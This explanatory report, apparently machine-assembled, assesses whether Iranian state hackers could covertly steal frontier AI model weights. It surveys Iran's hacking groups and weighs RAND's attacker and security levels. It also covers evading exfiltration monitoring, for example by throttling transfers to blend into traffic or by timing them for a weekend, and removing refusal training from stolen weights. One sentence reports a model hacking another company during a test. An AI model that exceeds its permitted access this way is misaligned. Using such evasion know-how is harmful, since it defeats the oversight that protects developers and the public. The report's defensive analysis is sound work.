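# Could Iran steal a frontier AI model? Iranian state cyber operations and the covert theft of large files

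## Who carries out Iran's cyber operations, and what are model weights?

Iran runs one of the world's busiest state hacking programmes. Two government bodies direct most of it, and private contractors do much of the work. The victims include ministries, banks, universities, water utilities and defence firms on several continents. Meanwhile, AI companies have built models that a hostile state might well want. A trained AI model is stored as a set of files, so anyone who copies the files has the model. Could Iran's hackers copy these files from a leading AI company and send them to Iran before anyone noticed?

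People disagree about whether Iran could steal a frontier model because its record supports both views. Its hackers are best known for conspicuous operations that wiped computers, defaced screens, or published stolen emails in the name of a fictitious activist group. Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, told Congress in November 2026 that Iranian attacks on industrial sites had "historically been localized and caused minimal damage", according to *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), a story by the news agency Report that relays Bloomberg. On this evidence, Iran seems poorly suited to a patient theft.

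But famous attacks are an unrepresentative sample of Iran's cyber operations. Destructive attacks are quickly noticed, while successful spying goes unrecorded until someone discovers it, so the public record overstates the share of conspicuous operations. The security company Rapid7 makes a similar point in *Iran's Cyber Playbook in the Escalating Regional Conflict* (2026), which says that defacements get the headlines while the larger risk often lies in covert access that Iranian groups set up elsewhere. Rapid7 sells defences against such intrusions and has a commercial reason to emphasise them, but the sampling problem exists regardless.

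### Weights, frontier models and the terms of a theft

A large AI model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The *model weights* are, roughly, the numbers it multiplies by, and the largest systems have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets their values and requires a great deal of expensive computing. After training, the weights stay fixed and are stored in files that total roughly a terabyte for a leading model. Anyone who has those files, suitable hardware and the right software can get the same answers as the developer's paying customers.

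Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the controls that the developer applies on its own servers, such as filters that block dangerous requests, logs of what users ask, and the power to close an account. The model's training to refuse some requests is stored in the weights, but whoever holds them can usually remove it with further training.

A *frontier model* is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A model that qualified two years ago probably does not now. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so theft is only a concern for models whose owners keep the weights private.

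*Exfiltration* means moving data out of a victim's network to a place the intruder controls. An intruder can spend months in a network without exfiltrating anything. *Dwell time* is the time between the intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. A covert thief has to do all the work within the dwell time, including finding and copying the files. Hackers who wipe a company's computers reveal the intrusion that day, which ends the dwell time. A long dwell time is evidence of the intruder's stealth, but also of weak monitoring by the victim, and it is often hard to say how much each contributed.

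### The two sponsors

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) is a military force under the direct control of Iran's supreme leader. The Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS) is the civilian intelligence service, under the presidency. *Beyond Hacktivism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that each runs its own hacking groups. A Supreme Council of Cyberspace oversees strategy, but Rapid7 finds no central command that assigns the work.

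According to Rapid7, IRGC-linked groups engage in espionage, password theft, influence campaigns and disruption timed to political events, while MOIS-linked groups lean towards intelligence collection and long-term access. One might therefore guess that the MOIS, as the more patient of the two agencies, would be more likely to go after an AI model.

This division does not hold up very well, because each agency has both loud and quiet teams. In March 2026 the US government alleged that the MOIS was behind Handala, the most aggressive of the invented activist groups. The FBI described a common "playbook" of destructive attacks and psychological operations with stolen data, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Disrupts Iranian Cyber Enabled Psychological Operations*. *The Iranian Cyber Capability 2026*, a survey by Fokker and Fernández Provecho (2026) for the security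 company Trellix, attributes one of the quieter Iranian espionage efforts, a campaign of several years against Western aerospace and defence firms, to a group that works under IRGC direction.

### Contractors and invented activists

Contractors do much of the hacking for the Iranian state. The best documented is the Mabna Institute, a Tehran company. US prosecutors first charged people connected to it in 2018 and unsealed a wider indictment on 18 August 2026 (Iran Watch, *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that two men founded Mabna in about 2013 to help Iranian universities and research bodies steal access to foreign scientific work. They say it employed hackers for hire, accepted contracts from government and private clients, and ran a phishing campaign against professors on behalf of the IRGC. Two websites then allegedly sold the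 stolen papers and library access to customers inside Iran.

The U.S. Treasury Department announced sanctions six days after the indictment. Its *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* listed five alleged hackers, four of whom are also defendants in the Mabna case. Yet Treasury says the MOIS directs their group. The group's co-leader, Behzad Mesri, is also a Mabna defendant and had been under US sanctions since 2018. The two documents can both be right, because contractors can change clients or work for several at once. The campaign against professors for the IRGC ran until at least December 2017, and Treasury's account of the group begins in the summer of 2023.

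Treasury says three of the men did most of the break-ins, and that since late 2023 they have taken data from US energy companies, defence contractors, hospitals, banks and information technology firms. It also says some members put their own profit ahead of the ministry's business. In spring 2025 two of them allegedly broke into an Iranian telecommunications company and took its data. Another had earlier seized a wallet holding a little over $30,000 in Bitcoin. These are allegations and administrative findings, and no court has tested them. If they are roughly accurate, hired hackers let Iran attempt more, but people who rob a company in their own country may not keep quiet about stolen model weights that others would pay a great deal for.

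Little separates contractors from officials. One of the men in an earlier US case also worked for an IRGC electronic warfare and cyber defence unit, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Charges Four Iranian Nationals for Multi-Year Cyber Campaign*.

Iranian state hackers also claim attacks under front personas, which are invented activist identities. CyberAv3ngers presented itself as a group of activists angry about Gaza when it broke into American water systems in 2023, and the US Treasury later sanctioned six officials of the IRGC's Cyber-Electronic Command for directing the operation. In March 2026, the Justice Department seized four web domains belonging to Handala and two related personas, Homeland Justice and Karma Below, which investigators had connected through shared leak sites and Iranian internet addresses. CSIS had earlier listed Handala among the groups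 without an official tie to the Iranian government, but the Justice Department's action made that listing out of date. There were also dozens of groups of real sympathisers by early March 2026, and they vary a lot in skill and honesty.

The people behind a public persona may be useful for a theft that is meant to stay secret, even though the persona itself is not. Homeland Justice became known for destructive attacks on Albania. In mid-2025, according to Fokker and Fernández Provecho, the same actor turned to spying on diplomats through a compromised foreign ministry mail system. The name attached to an attack shows how its sponsors wanted the public to see it, so it is weak evidence of what the operators can do in secret.

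### The groups, and why their names overlap

Researchers name each cluster of intrusions that they think is the work of one team. One naming scheme uses "APT", for "advanced persistent threat", followed by a number. The table lists the groups most relevant to whether Iran could steal model weights. In the table, *password spraying* means trying a few common passwords against many accounts, a *wiper* is malicious software that destroys data, and *hack-and-leak* means stealing data in order to publish it.

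The Cipher Brief's *Iran's Digital War Machine Targeting U.S. Infrastructure* connects the Handala persona to a team that researchers call Void Manticore. TechTarget's *News brief*, which relays research by the security company KELA, says Iran backs Agrius but doesn't name an agency.

| Group | Sponsor | Usual aim | Usual method | Who attributes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT33 | IRGC | Espionage on aviation, defence and energy firms | Password spraying, phishing | CSIS |
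| APT34 (OilRig) | MOIS | Espionage on Middle Eastern governments, telecoms and energy | Custom backdoors that take orders through email and other routine traffic | CSIS, Rapid7 |
| APT35 (Charming Kitten) | IRGC | Espionage on diplomats, journalists and academics | Phishing for passwords and login codes | CSIS, Rapid7 |
| APT42 | IRGC | Surveillance of dissidents, activists and officials | Long personal contact, then theft of logins | Fokker and Fernández Provecho |
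| MuddyWater | MOIS | Espionage on governments, telecoms and banks | Phishing, then ordinary remote-support software or custom backdoors | CSIS, Rapid7 |
| Agrius | Iranian state, agency unspecified | Destruction | Destructive malware in disguise | TechTarget |
| Void Manticore (Handala) | MOIS | Intimidation and revenge | Wipers, hack-and-leak | U.S. Justice Department, The Cipher Brief |
| UNC1549 | IRGC | Espionage on aerospace, defence and telecoms | Fake job offers, malware with legitimate signing certificates | Fokker and Fernández Provecho, as Tortoiseshell |

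Some of these attributions are better supported than others. An FBI affidavit supports the one for Handala. Rapid7's attribution of MuddyWater has support from the US cyber agency CISA, which has called the group an Iranian government-sponsored actor. The attributions in the other rows come from companies and a think tank, whose evidence outsiders can only partly check.

The names overlap because every company sees different victims. Each company groups the incidents it knows about by shared malware, servers and habits, so companies with different customers draw the boundaries between groups differently. They also use different naming schemes. Microsoft calls Iranian groups Sandstorms and CrowdStrike calls them Kittens, so MuddyWater is also Mango Sandstorm and Static Kitten. Often, though, different companies' names don't refer to exactly the same group. Fokker and Fernández Provecho's profile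 of Tortoiseshell combines Google's work on UNC1549 with Check Point's on "Nimbus Manticore" and Prodaft's on "Subtle Snail". These could be one team under four names, or a few teams that share tools.

Identifying a group's sponsor is harder still, because tools and perhaps people move between the agencies. A group that phished American experts on Iran in the summer of 2025 behaved in some ways like both IRGC and MOIS clusters, and nobody has established which agency it worked for. One Cipher Brief article calls Handala a front for an IRGC-sponsored actor in one paragraph and for an MOIS-affiliated actor a little later. Adding up Iran's abilities across these group names risks counting one team twice or attributing one team's patience to another. It is safer to reason from particular operations and treat the group names as approximate.

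### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a campaign of air strikes on Iran, and the hacking units were among the targets. Forbes reported that the strikes killed at least two men accused of running cyber operations. One had been under US indictment since 2020 for hacking aerospace and defence companies. The other was Seyed Yahya Hosseiny Panjaki, a deputy intelligence minister who, according to Forbes's unnamed sources, ran the MOIS unit that controlled Handala. The Israeli military's list of the dead, published in The Jerusalem Post, names the holder of that post as Sayed Yahya Hamidi, apparently the same man. On 4 March Israel said it had bombed Iran's cyber warfare headquarters in Tehran. RANE's *IDF Says It Struck Iran's Cyber Warfare Headquarters* (2026) said the damage and casualties were still unclear, and Miller, in *Israel says it knocked out Iran's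 cyber warfare headquarters*, left open whether the strike would weaken Iran's capability much. The Cipher Brief later reported that satellite images confirmed the compound's destruction. Handala nonetheless claimed a large wiper attack on an American medical technology company on 11 March, after Panjaki's death. The Soufan Center's *Cyber Operations as Iran's Asymmetric Leverage* (2026) took that attack as proof that Iran still had high-end offensive ability. The attack does show that a team could still act, but it may well have been prepared before the strikes, and it reveals little about how well Iran can replace experienced people.

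Iran also cut most of its population off from the internet. The blackout lasted 88 days and reduced connectivity to about one percent of its pre-war level, according to VOA's *Iran government spokesperson confirms internet slowdown in the country*. Traffic data from Cloudflare (2026) show only a partial return from 26 May. *The price of access* (Payande, 2026) describes a tiered system that kept some users online, and a threat analyst told The Cipher Brief that state-aligned hackers had switched to Starlink satellite connections. One sign that such blackouts do hamper some teams is that Infy, a long-running espionage group, went silent from 8 to 27 January, during an earlier shutdown. Fokker and Fernández Provecho read the coincidence as evidence of state coordination, but operators who had lost their connection would also have gone silent.

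The fighting paused with a ceasefire on 8 April. A memorandum in June soon fell apart, and by 1 December talks remained stuck while the US kept up a naval blockade, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). In the weeks after the ceasefire, Check Point counted 15% more Iran-linked cyber operations against Israel and 10% more in the Gulf, according to La Nueva España's *Irán intensifica con IA la guerra cibernética contra objetivos críticos* (2026). Detected attempts inside the United States fell, and experts quoted in the same article suggested that Iran might have moved to quiet espionage. The fall could also have happened because the units had lost the staff to make such attempts.

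## What does it take to steal a model's weights unnoticed?

Breaking into an AI company does not give a hacker its model. An attacker who wants to steal the weights in secret and then use them has to meet six requirements:

1. Enter a well-defended company.
2. Stay hidden.
3. Reach an account or machine that can read the weights.
4. Move the files out without raising an alarm.
5. Keep the theft secret afterwards.
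6. Run the model.

To steal the weights, an attacker must get in, stay hidden, gain access to the files and transfer them out. An attacker who does all four still has the files even if someone later discovers the theft or the attacker cannot run the model.

### Getting in, hiding and finding the weights

Entry is probably the easiest of the six. RAND (2024), a study by the American research organisation and the public source most people in the field start from, lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords to bribing an employee or tampering with a supplier's software. A company has to defend against all of them, because strong protection against one kind of attack does nothing about another. RAND points out that Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily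 in security. An attacker will probably get into a large AI company with many staff and suppliers eventually.

Staying hidden is harder because the intruder has to learn where the weights are, who can read them and how the company watches its network, and most of these steps leave traces in logs. A careful company also plants honeypots, which are decoy machines or files that no employee has any reason to touch. RAND says that most advanced state-linked intruders persist for years before anyone discovers them, but the study it cites is about how long unknown software flaws survive. That doesn't show how long intruders stay hidden, because a flaw can stay secret for years even if each intrusion that exploits it lasts a few days.

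Then the intruder has to reach the weights. Most employees never need to read the weight files, because they send the model questions through a program that returns its answers. A company can therefore withhold the files from nearly everyone. An intruder who takes over an ordinary employee's account might be able to use the model but not copy it.

Weights are hard for a company to protect because they are in constant use. Encryption protects a file in storage, but the servers that answer customers normally have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and a popular model runs on many servers. *Confidential computing* partly solves this by having the processor seal off data while working on it, even from the machine's administrators. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production use.

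Copies of the weights may also exist in less well guarded places. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centre security hosted by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, and expected companies to confine them to data centres over time. An employee who can already read the weights doesn't need to break in, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

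### How large are the files, and how long do they take to move?

Companies that keep their weights private rarely publish the size of their models, so this section uses a published model as its example. On 29 October 2026, the French company Mistral put the weights of Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anyone can now download them, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The weights consist of about one trillion numbers, called parameters.

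A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) in a common format that uses 16 bits, or 2 bytes, for each parameter. Rounding each number to 8 bits cuts this to 1 TB, and rounding to 4 bits cuts it to 0.5 TB. Rounding makes the model's answers somewhat worse, usually by very little at 8 bits and by more at 4. Developers often run rounded versions to save money, so a thief may find a smaller copy already made.

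Mistral Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its parameters at each step. It has 128 specialised subnetworks and uses four of them at a time, along with another that it always uses. This makes the model cheaper to run but doesn't help a thief much, because the four change from step to step and a working copy needs every subnetwork.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second needs 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to transfer it. The table gives the times for other sizes and speeds, assuming that the transfer never stops.

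| Size of the files | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 MB/s | 100 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (16 bits per parameter) | 4.4 hours | 44 hours | 23 days | 231 days |
| 1 TB (8 bits) | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 11.6 days | 116 days |
| 0.5 TB (4 bits) | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 5.8 days | 58 days |

Many office connections reach 1 Gbit/s, so speed is not much of an obstacle, but a fast transfer is conspicuous. A thief can slow down to blend in with ordinary traffic, but at 1 MB/s the thief has to stay hidden for another week and a half while the transfer runs.

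### When does size give a thief away?

RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Servers that run a language model mostly send out text, which takes up little space. At about six bytes per English word, 1 TB is roughly 170 billion words. A company could therefore limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If a group of servers could send out no more than 100 kB per second, a thief would need almost four months to extract 1 TB.

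Experts disagree about whether such limits work in practice. Some of RAND's experts called them incredibly useful, with little burden on legitimate users, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. They may disagree partly about where the limit applies. The biggest AI services send out billions of words a day, so a cap on a whole company's traffic would have to be loose enough that a patient thief could stay under it. A cap on each group of servers can be much tighter, but it only works if data can't leave those servers by another route.

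The volume of outgoing data is a poor warning sign on a network that moves terabytes every day. Suppose a company sends 100 TB a day to its backups, cloud providers and partners. A thief who sends out 1 TB over ten days adds 0.1% to that traffic, which nobody would notice from the total. Defenders would have to check which machine sent the data and where it went. AI developers are especially exposed because they routinely move very large files, including training data and copies of the weights themselves, so a theft could look a lot like a normal transfer to another data centre.

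Size also gives little protection against someone who can carry the files out, since a portable drive can hold several terabytes. An alarm helps only if someone acts on it in time. A 1 TB transfer that starts on a Friday evening at 1 Gbit/s can finish before midnight, so an analyst who reads the alert on Monday can only establish what was taken.

The protection doesn't extend to a developer's methods either. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND study, examines the techniques and know-how that go into building better models. A company can isolate its weights as a single digital object, but an employee can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation. A spy who can't get a terabyte out might settle for the techniques, but the spy's government would then have to train its own model with them, which costs far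 more than running a stolen one.

### What happens after the copy?

A thief can keep running a stolen model after the theft is discovered, because the developer can't recall the copy or switch it off. But discovery lets the victim close the route the thief used and gives the victim's government a reason to retaliate. It also leads people to watch for signs that someone is using the model.

The theft also has to stay secret for a long time. Investigators may review old logs months later, and everyone who uses the stolen model will know something about it. A state that relies on contractors, as Iran does, has more people to keep quiet.

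Finally, the thief must be able to run the model. RAND says this requires computing power for inference (running a trained model to get answers) and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together). A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Every example on Mistral's information page for Mistral Large 4 uses eight graphics processors, according to news.at.

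Having to succeed at several steps in a row lowers the odds of a theft, but not by as much as multiplying the odds of each step suggests. A hypothetical team with an 80% chance of success at each of entry, hiding, access and transfer would get the files 41% of the time if those chances were independent. They are not, because the skill that gets a team past one step usually helps with the next. A state can also try several companies, or the same one repeatedly, although a failed attempt may alert the target.

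### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND interviewed 32 people about how capable an attacker would have to be to meet all six requirements. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six security industry experts, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two insider-threat specialists.

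The study sorts attacks into five levels of *operational capacity*, from OC1 to OC5. The table condenses the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted in 2026.

| Level | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | Hobbyists |
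| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
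| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and similar work, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades, along with state resources | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

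The figures are ceilings, so an OC4 operation is roughly comparable to, or less capable than, 100 such people working for a year. The levels describe operations rather than countries, so Iran can't be assigned a single level. The same government might run a careless OC2 phishing campaign and a serious OC4 operation in the same month. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

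The experts then estimated how feasible each attack vector was at each level, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table shows some of RAND's scores.

| Route towards the weights | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking people (social engineering) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access after entry | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
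| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting a recruit hired by the company | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Breaking physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 |

According to these scores, a capable criminal gang is about as good at tricking people as a top intelligence agency. They differ in how well they can get past deeper defenses, such as networks cut off from the outside or protection built into the hardware. Iran's long record of successful phishing is therefore weak evidence about whether its hackers could get past those defenses.

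The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic, widely available security, except where an attack is aimed at a specific defence. A frontier developer should be better defended. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps an attacker towards stealing the weights, even if getting them would take several more steps. So a 5 for social engineering doesn't mean that an attacker would probably get the model that way.

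The numbers are also expert judgements, which RAND describes as a rough "center of mass" of opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. They agreed less about OC4 and OC5, which cover state operations and so matter most for Iran, than about OC1 to OC3.

Some of the scores may also be out of date. The experts gave distillation, training one model on another's answers, only a 2 for an OC4 operation. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported numerous cases of Chinese companies distilling their models, according to the Reuters journalist Alper in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Distillation is not quite comparable to stealing the weights, since a distilled model may copy only part of the original's ability, but a score of 2 now looks low.

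### What would stop each kind of attacker?

RAND proposes a security level for defenders to match each level of attacker. A company at security level 3 (SL3) could probably stop the criminal groups and insiders that RAND classes as OC3. Its staff would work with the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and it would have two independent layers of security in case one failed.

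SL4 is meant to stop most OC4 operations. It requires four independent layers of security, isolated storage, and hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data, which an intruder who controls the software can't remove. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely disconnected network except where customers are using the model. Even then, RAND says only that such a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 it judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

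The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Given this disagreement, the security levels are better read as a checklist than as a guarantee.

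### How well do AI companies guard their weights now?

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that the size of the files would make them harder to steal. But it did not claim that the security standard it adopted at the time would stop state hackers who target the company specifically, such as Iranian hackers trying to steal its model.

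Most leading developers probably have basic security in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the measures at the lower security levels closely match good industry practice, and that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them. Those levels are meant to stop only amateurs and opportunists. Yet in the researchers' own survey of experts, several routes to a company's know-how looked feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Most of these routes come from human and organisational mistakes, which could also help someone trying to steal the weights.

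SL5, the top security level, is a long way off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first revision of a detailed standard, came out in May 2026, so specialists were still working out what SL5 would involve two years after the RAND study. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led that study, proposes an urgent national effort by the United States to reach SL5 and warns that AI will make less well-resourced attackers more dangerous. Nevo helped define SL5 and is obviously attached to it, but the warning about weaker attackers doesn't depend on that, and it is the argument most relevant to Iran.

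Politicians have been more critical. In September 2026, ten members of the US House of Representatives complained that OpenAI had gone about a week without knowing that its model had hacked another company during a test, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. A lapse in testing is only indirect evidence about how OpenAI guards its weights. Around the end of that month another member, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reported that he asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights, and for an account of their defences. That he had to ask suggests the companies had made little of this public.

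### Have weights already got out?

Model weights have been taken before, but the best-known cases are leaks. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly online. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about a fifteenth the size of a trillion-parameter model in the same format. In January 2024 a Mistral model that came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 appeared online in a similar way, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

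In both the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, outsiders whom the developer trusted already had the weights, so nobody had to break into the developer's network, hide there or gain access to the files. The leakers also made no attempt at secrecy, whereas a state would want to keep the model to itself. The leaks show how easily weights can spread once copies leave the developer's control, but they provide very little evidence about how hard it would be to take a closely guarded model from a data centre.

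Alper reported in autumn 2026 that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing model weights. That is mildly reassuring, since several states would have wanted a leading American model by then. But many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. As with Iran's spying in general, the public record would not include a theft that nobody had discovered, and a company that discovered one might choose not to disclose it.

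## Why are Iran's best-known operations destructive or public?

Iran's best-known cyber operations were conspicuous. Whether this suggests Iran would struggle to steal model weights covertly depends on whether the operators lacked the skill to work quietly or wanted people to notice.

### Shamoon and the Sands casino

On 15 August 2012, malware that researchers named Shamoon ran across the office network of Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Aramco said it damaged about 30,000 workstations. When a user deletes a file, the computer normally removes only its record of where the file is, so a specialist can often recover the contents. Shamoon was a wiper, which means it wrote other data over the contents, so they could be restored only from a backup. The data it wrote was a fragment of a picture of a burning American flag. Shamoon also overwrote the part of the disk that a computer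 reads first when it starts, so the machines could not boot. Oil production continued because it ran on separate systems.

A new version hit Saudi organisations, including the civil aviation authority, in several waves between November 2016 and January 2017. It contained login details from the victims' own networks, so someone must have broken in earlier to collect them. In December 2018 a third version hit Saipem, an Italian oil services firm that did a lot of business with Aramco. Saipem said it lost between 300 and 400 servers and up to 100 personal computers.

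There is fairly good evidence that Iran was behind Shamoon, but the evidence for any particular team is weak. American officials blamed Iran for the Aramco attack, at first anonymously, and in a leaked 2013 document the US National Security Agency treated Iran's responsibility as settled. The group most often suspected is APT33, an espionage group linked to the IRGC. In 2017 the security company FireEye found APT33 using a program that could install a different wiper, though it had not seen the group destroy anything. McAfee concluded that APT33, or someone imitating it, was probably responsible for the 2018 wave. Symantec found that APT33 had recently broken into one of the 2018 victims, but said some months later that it had found no further evidence linking APT33 to Shamoon. APT33 may have done the wiping or passed its access to another team, or two Iranian teams may have been in the same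 network by coincidence.

The attack on the casino company Las Vegas Sands had a more personal motive. In October 2013 its main owner, Sheldon Adelson, suggested that the United States explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. In February 2014 hackers wiped a large number of the company's computers and defaced its websites. Bloomberg Businessweek later reported that the hackers had guessed passwords at the company's smaller casino in Pennsylvania, found the login of a senior engineer who had visited from Las Vegas, and used it to reach the network at headquarters. Their wiper was only about 150 lines of code, but the magazine estimated that the attack would probably cost the company $40 million or more. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, publicly blamed Iran a year after the attack.

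The engineer's login is the most relevant detail for the theft of model weights, because it shows that an intruder who finds the right password at a branch office can get into a company's well-defended central systems. Even then, a hacker who wants to steal a model has to reach the one set of machines that holds it, while one who wants to wipe a network can destroy whatever he reaches.

### Albania: fourteen months inside, then a public blow

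The fullest public account of an Iranian destructive attack is *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), a joint FBI and CISA advisory based on an FBI investigation. Albania is a small NATO member that shelters the Mujahedin-e-Khalq (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group. According to *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, Albania provides 95% of its government services online, so an attack on the state's computers would quickly affect its people.

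The intruders got in about 14 months before the damage, through a flaw in an internet-facing Microsoft document-sharing server. The flaw had become public in 2019, about two years earlier, and Albania had evidently not fixed it. Within two months the intruders had planted small programs that let them return at will. In the first six months they searched officials' mailboxes from a hijacked account, then created a new account with broad control over the mail system.

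About eight months into the intrusion, the hackers sent thousands of requests to the mail servers, which returned roughly 3 to 20 gigabytes of data. The FBI and CISA call this "likely" email theft. The hackers took mail at other times too, so the total could be higher. Even so, 20 gigabytes is only 2% of a one-terabyte model. The agencies advise other organisations to watch for mail servers that send out "several GB", which suggests the theft was large enough for an attentive administrator to catch.

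In May and June 2022 the intruders mapped the network and collected more passwords. In June somebody set up a website and social media accounts under the name Homeland Justice and began posting anti-MEK messages. In July the attackers used a print server to spread a program that encrypted files and left what looked like a ransom note, along with an anti-MEK message on people's screens. When Albania's defenders started to respond, the attackers switched to a wiper. For about eight hours they connected from one server to machine after machine.

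Homeland Justice claimed the attack on 18 July and posted videos of it five days later. Until mid-August it ran polls that let followers choose which government documents it would release next. A second wave of attacks came in September, after Albania publicly blamed Iran and cut diplomatic relations. The advisory as first published said only that this wave "followed closely after" those steps, while the version now in the FBI and CISA archive calls it likely retaliation.

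The evidence fits a change of plan better than 14 months of preparation for the attack. The wiper's internal timestamp is 15 July 2022, and the attackers last edited their desktop picture on 13 July. Such dates are easy to fake, but the website and the mapping of the network also date from the last three months, while the theft of mail was much earlier. Microsoft, which investigated at the Albanian government's request, concluded that one team had broken in and stolen the mail and another had deployed the encryptor and the wiper. If that is right, a competent spying team had a government's mail for a year before somebody decided that a public attack was worth more than keeping the access.

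The timing of the attack suggests a motive. Researchers at the security company Mandiant, quoted in Vumetric's *Iranian Hackers Likely Behind Disruptive Cyberattacks Against Albanian Government* (2022), noted that it came less than a week before a conference that the MEK and its allies had planned for 23 and 24 July near the port of Durrës. Albania's prime minister thought the attackers had wanted to paralyse public services, erase the state's systems, steal its communications and spread chaos. CCDCOE adds that the exiles were at least a secondary target, given what Homeland Justice posted.

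### Stryker: wiping without a wiper

On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war, employees of the American medical device maker Stryker found that their work phones and laptops had been erased. The attackers had taken control of Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage staff devices and can use to erase a lost phone remotely. Stryker (2026) told hospitals in a letter that the attackers had used Intune to wipe laptops, phones and virtual servers, and had deployed no malware.

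A week later the company corrected the second point. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported on 23 March that investigators had found a malicious file that ran commands and let the attackers hide their activity. The file could not spread by itself. So this conspicuous attack also had a hidden stage, although the company did not say in its March statements how long it lasted.

The attack did real but temporary harm to Stryker. The attackers wiped thousands of devices and briefly disabled electronic ordering, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and some surgeries that needed custom-made implants had to be rescheduled. Stryker later told regulators that the attack had materially affected its first-quarter earnings. Healthcare Dive quotes an analyst who said the quarter's organic sales were about $317 million below market expectations, but Stryker kept its full-year forecast.

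To do this, the attackers needed administrator control over the company's devices, which isn't trivial to get. But they didn't need to write data-wiping malware or understand much about what was on the machines. Someone stealing model weights would need similar control over different systems, and would have to use it without being noticed.

### What Handala claims and what others confirm

A hack-and-leak operation can use material that isn't secret, recent or very interesting, as long as publishing it embarrasses or frightens someone. The operator also has a reason to exaggerate, because the claim reaches more people than any later correction. CSIS says that Iranian hacktivists often overstate their impact to cause confusion and make up for limited ability.

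Handala, the persona that US officials attribute to the MOIS, gave reporters a lot of material to check in 2026. It claimed the Stryker attack, and TechRadar's *US medtech giant Stryker suffers outage after apparent Iranian cyberattack* includes its figures. It also published emails from FBI director Kash Patel's personal account. In October, the Iranian news agency Fars reported that Handala had stolen from an archive of Israeli court and police recordings, and Yeni Şafak's *Iranian group Handala claims theft of 150GB of Israeli data* relayed the claim. On 4 December, Reuters published an investigation, *‘Iran-linked’ hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats to jails* (2026).

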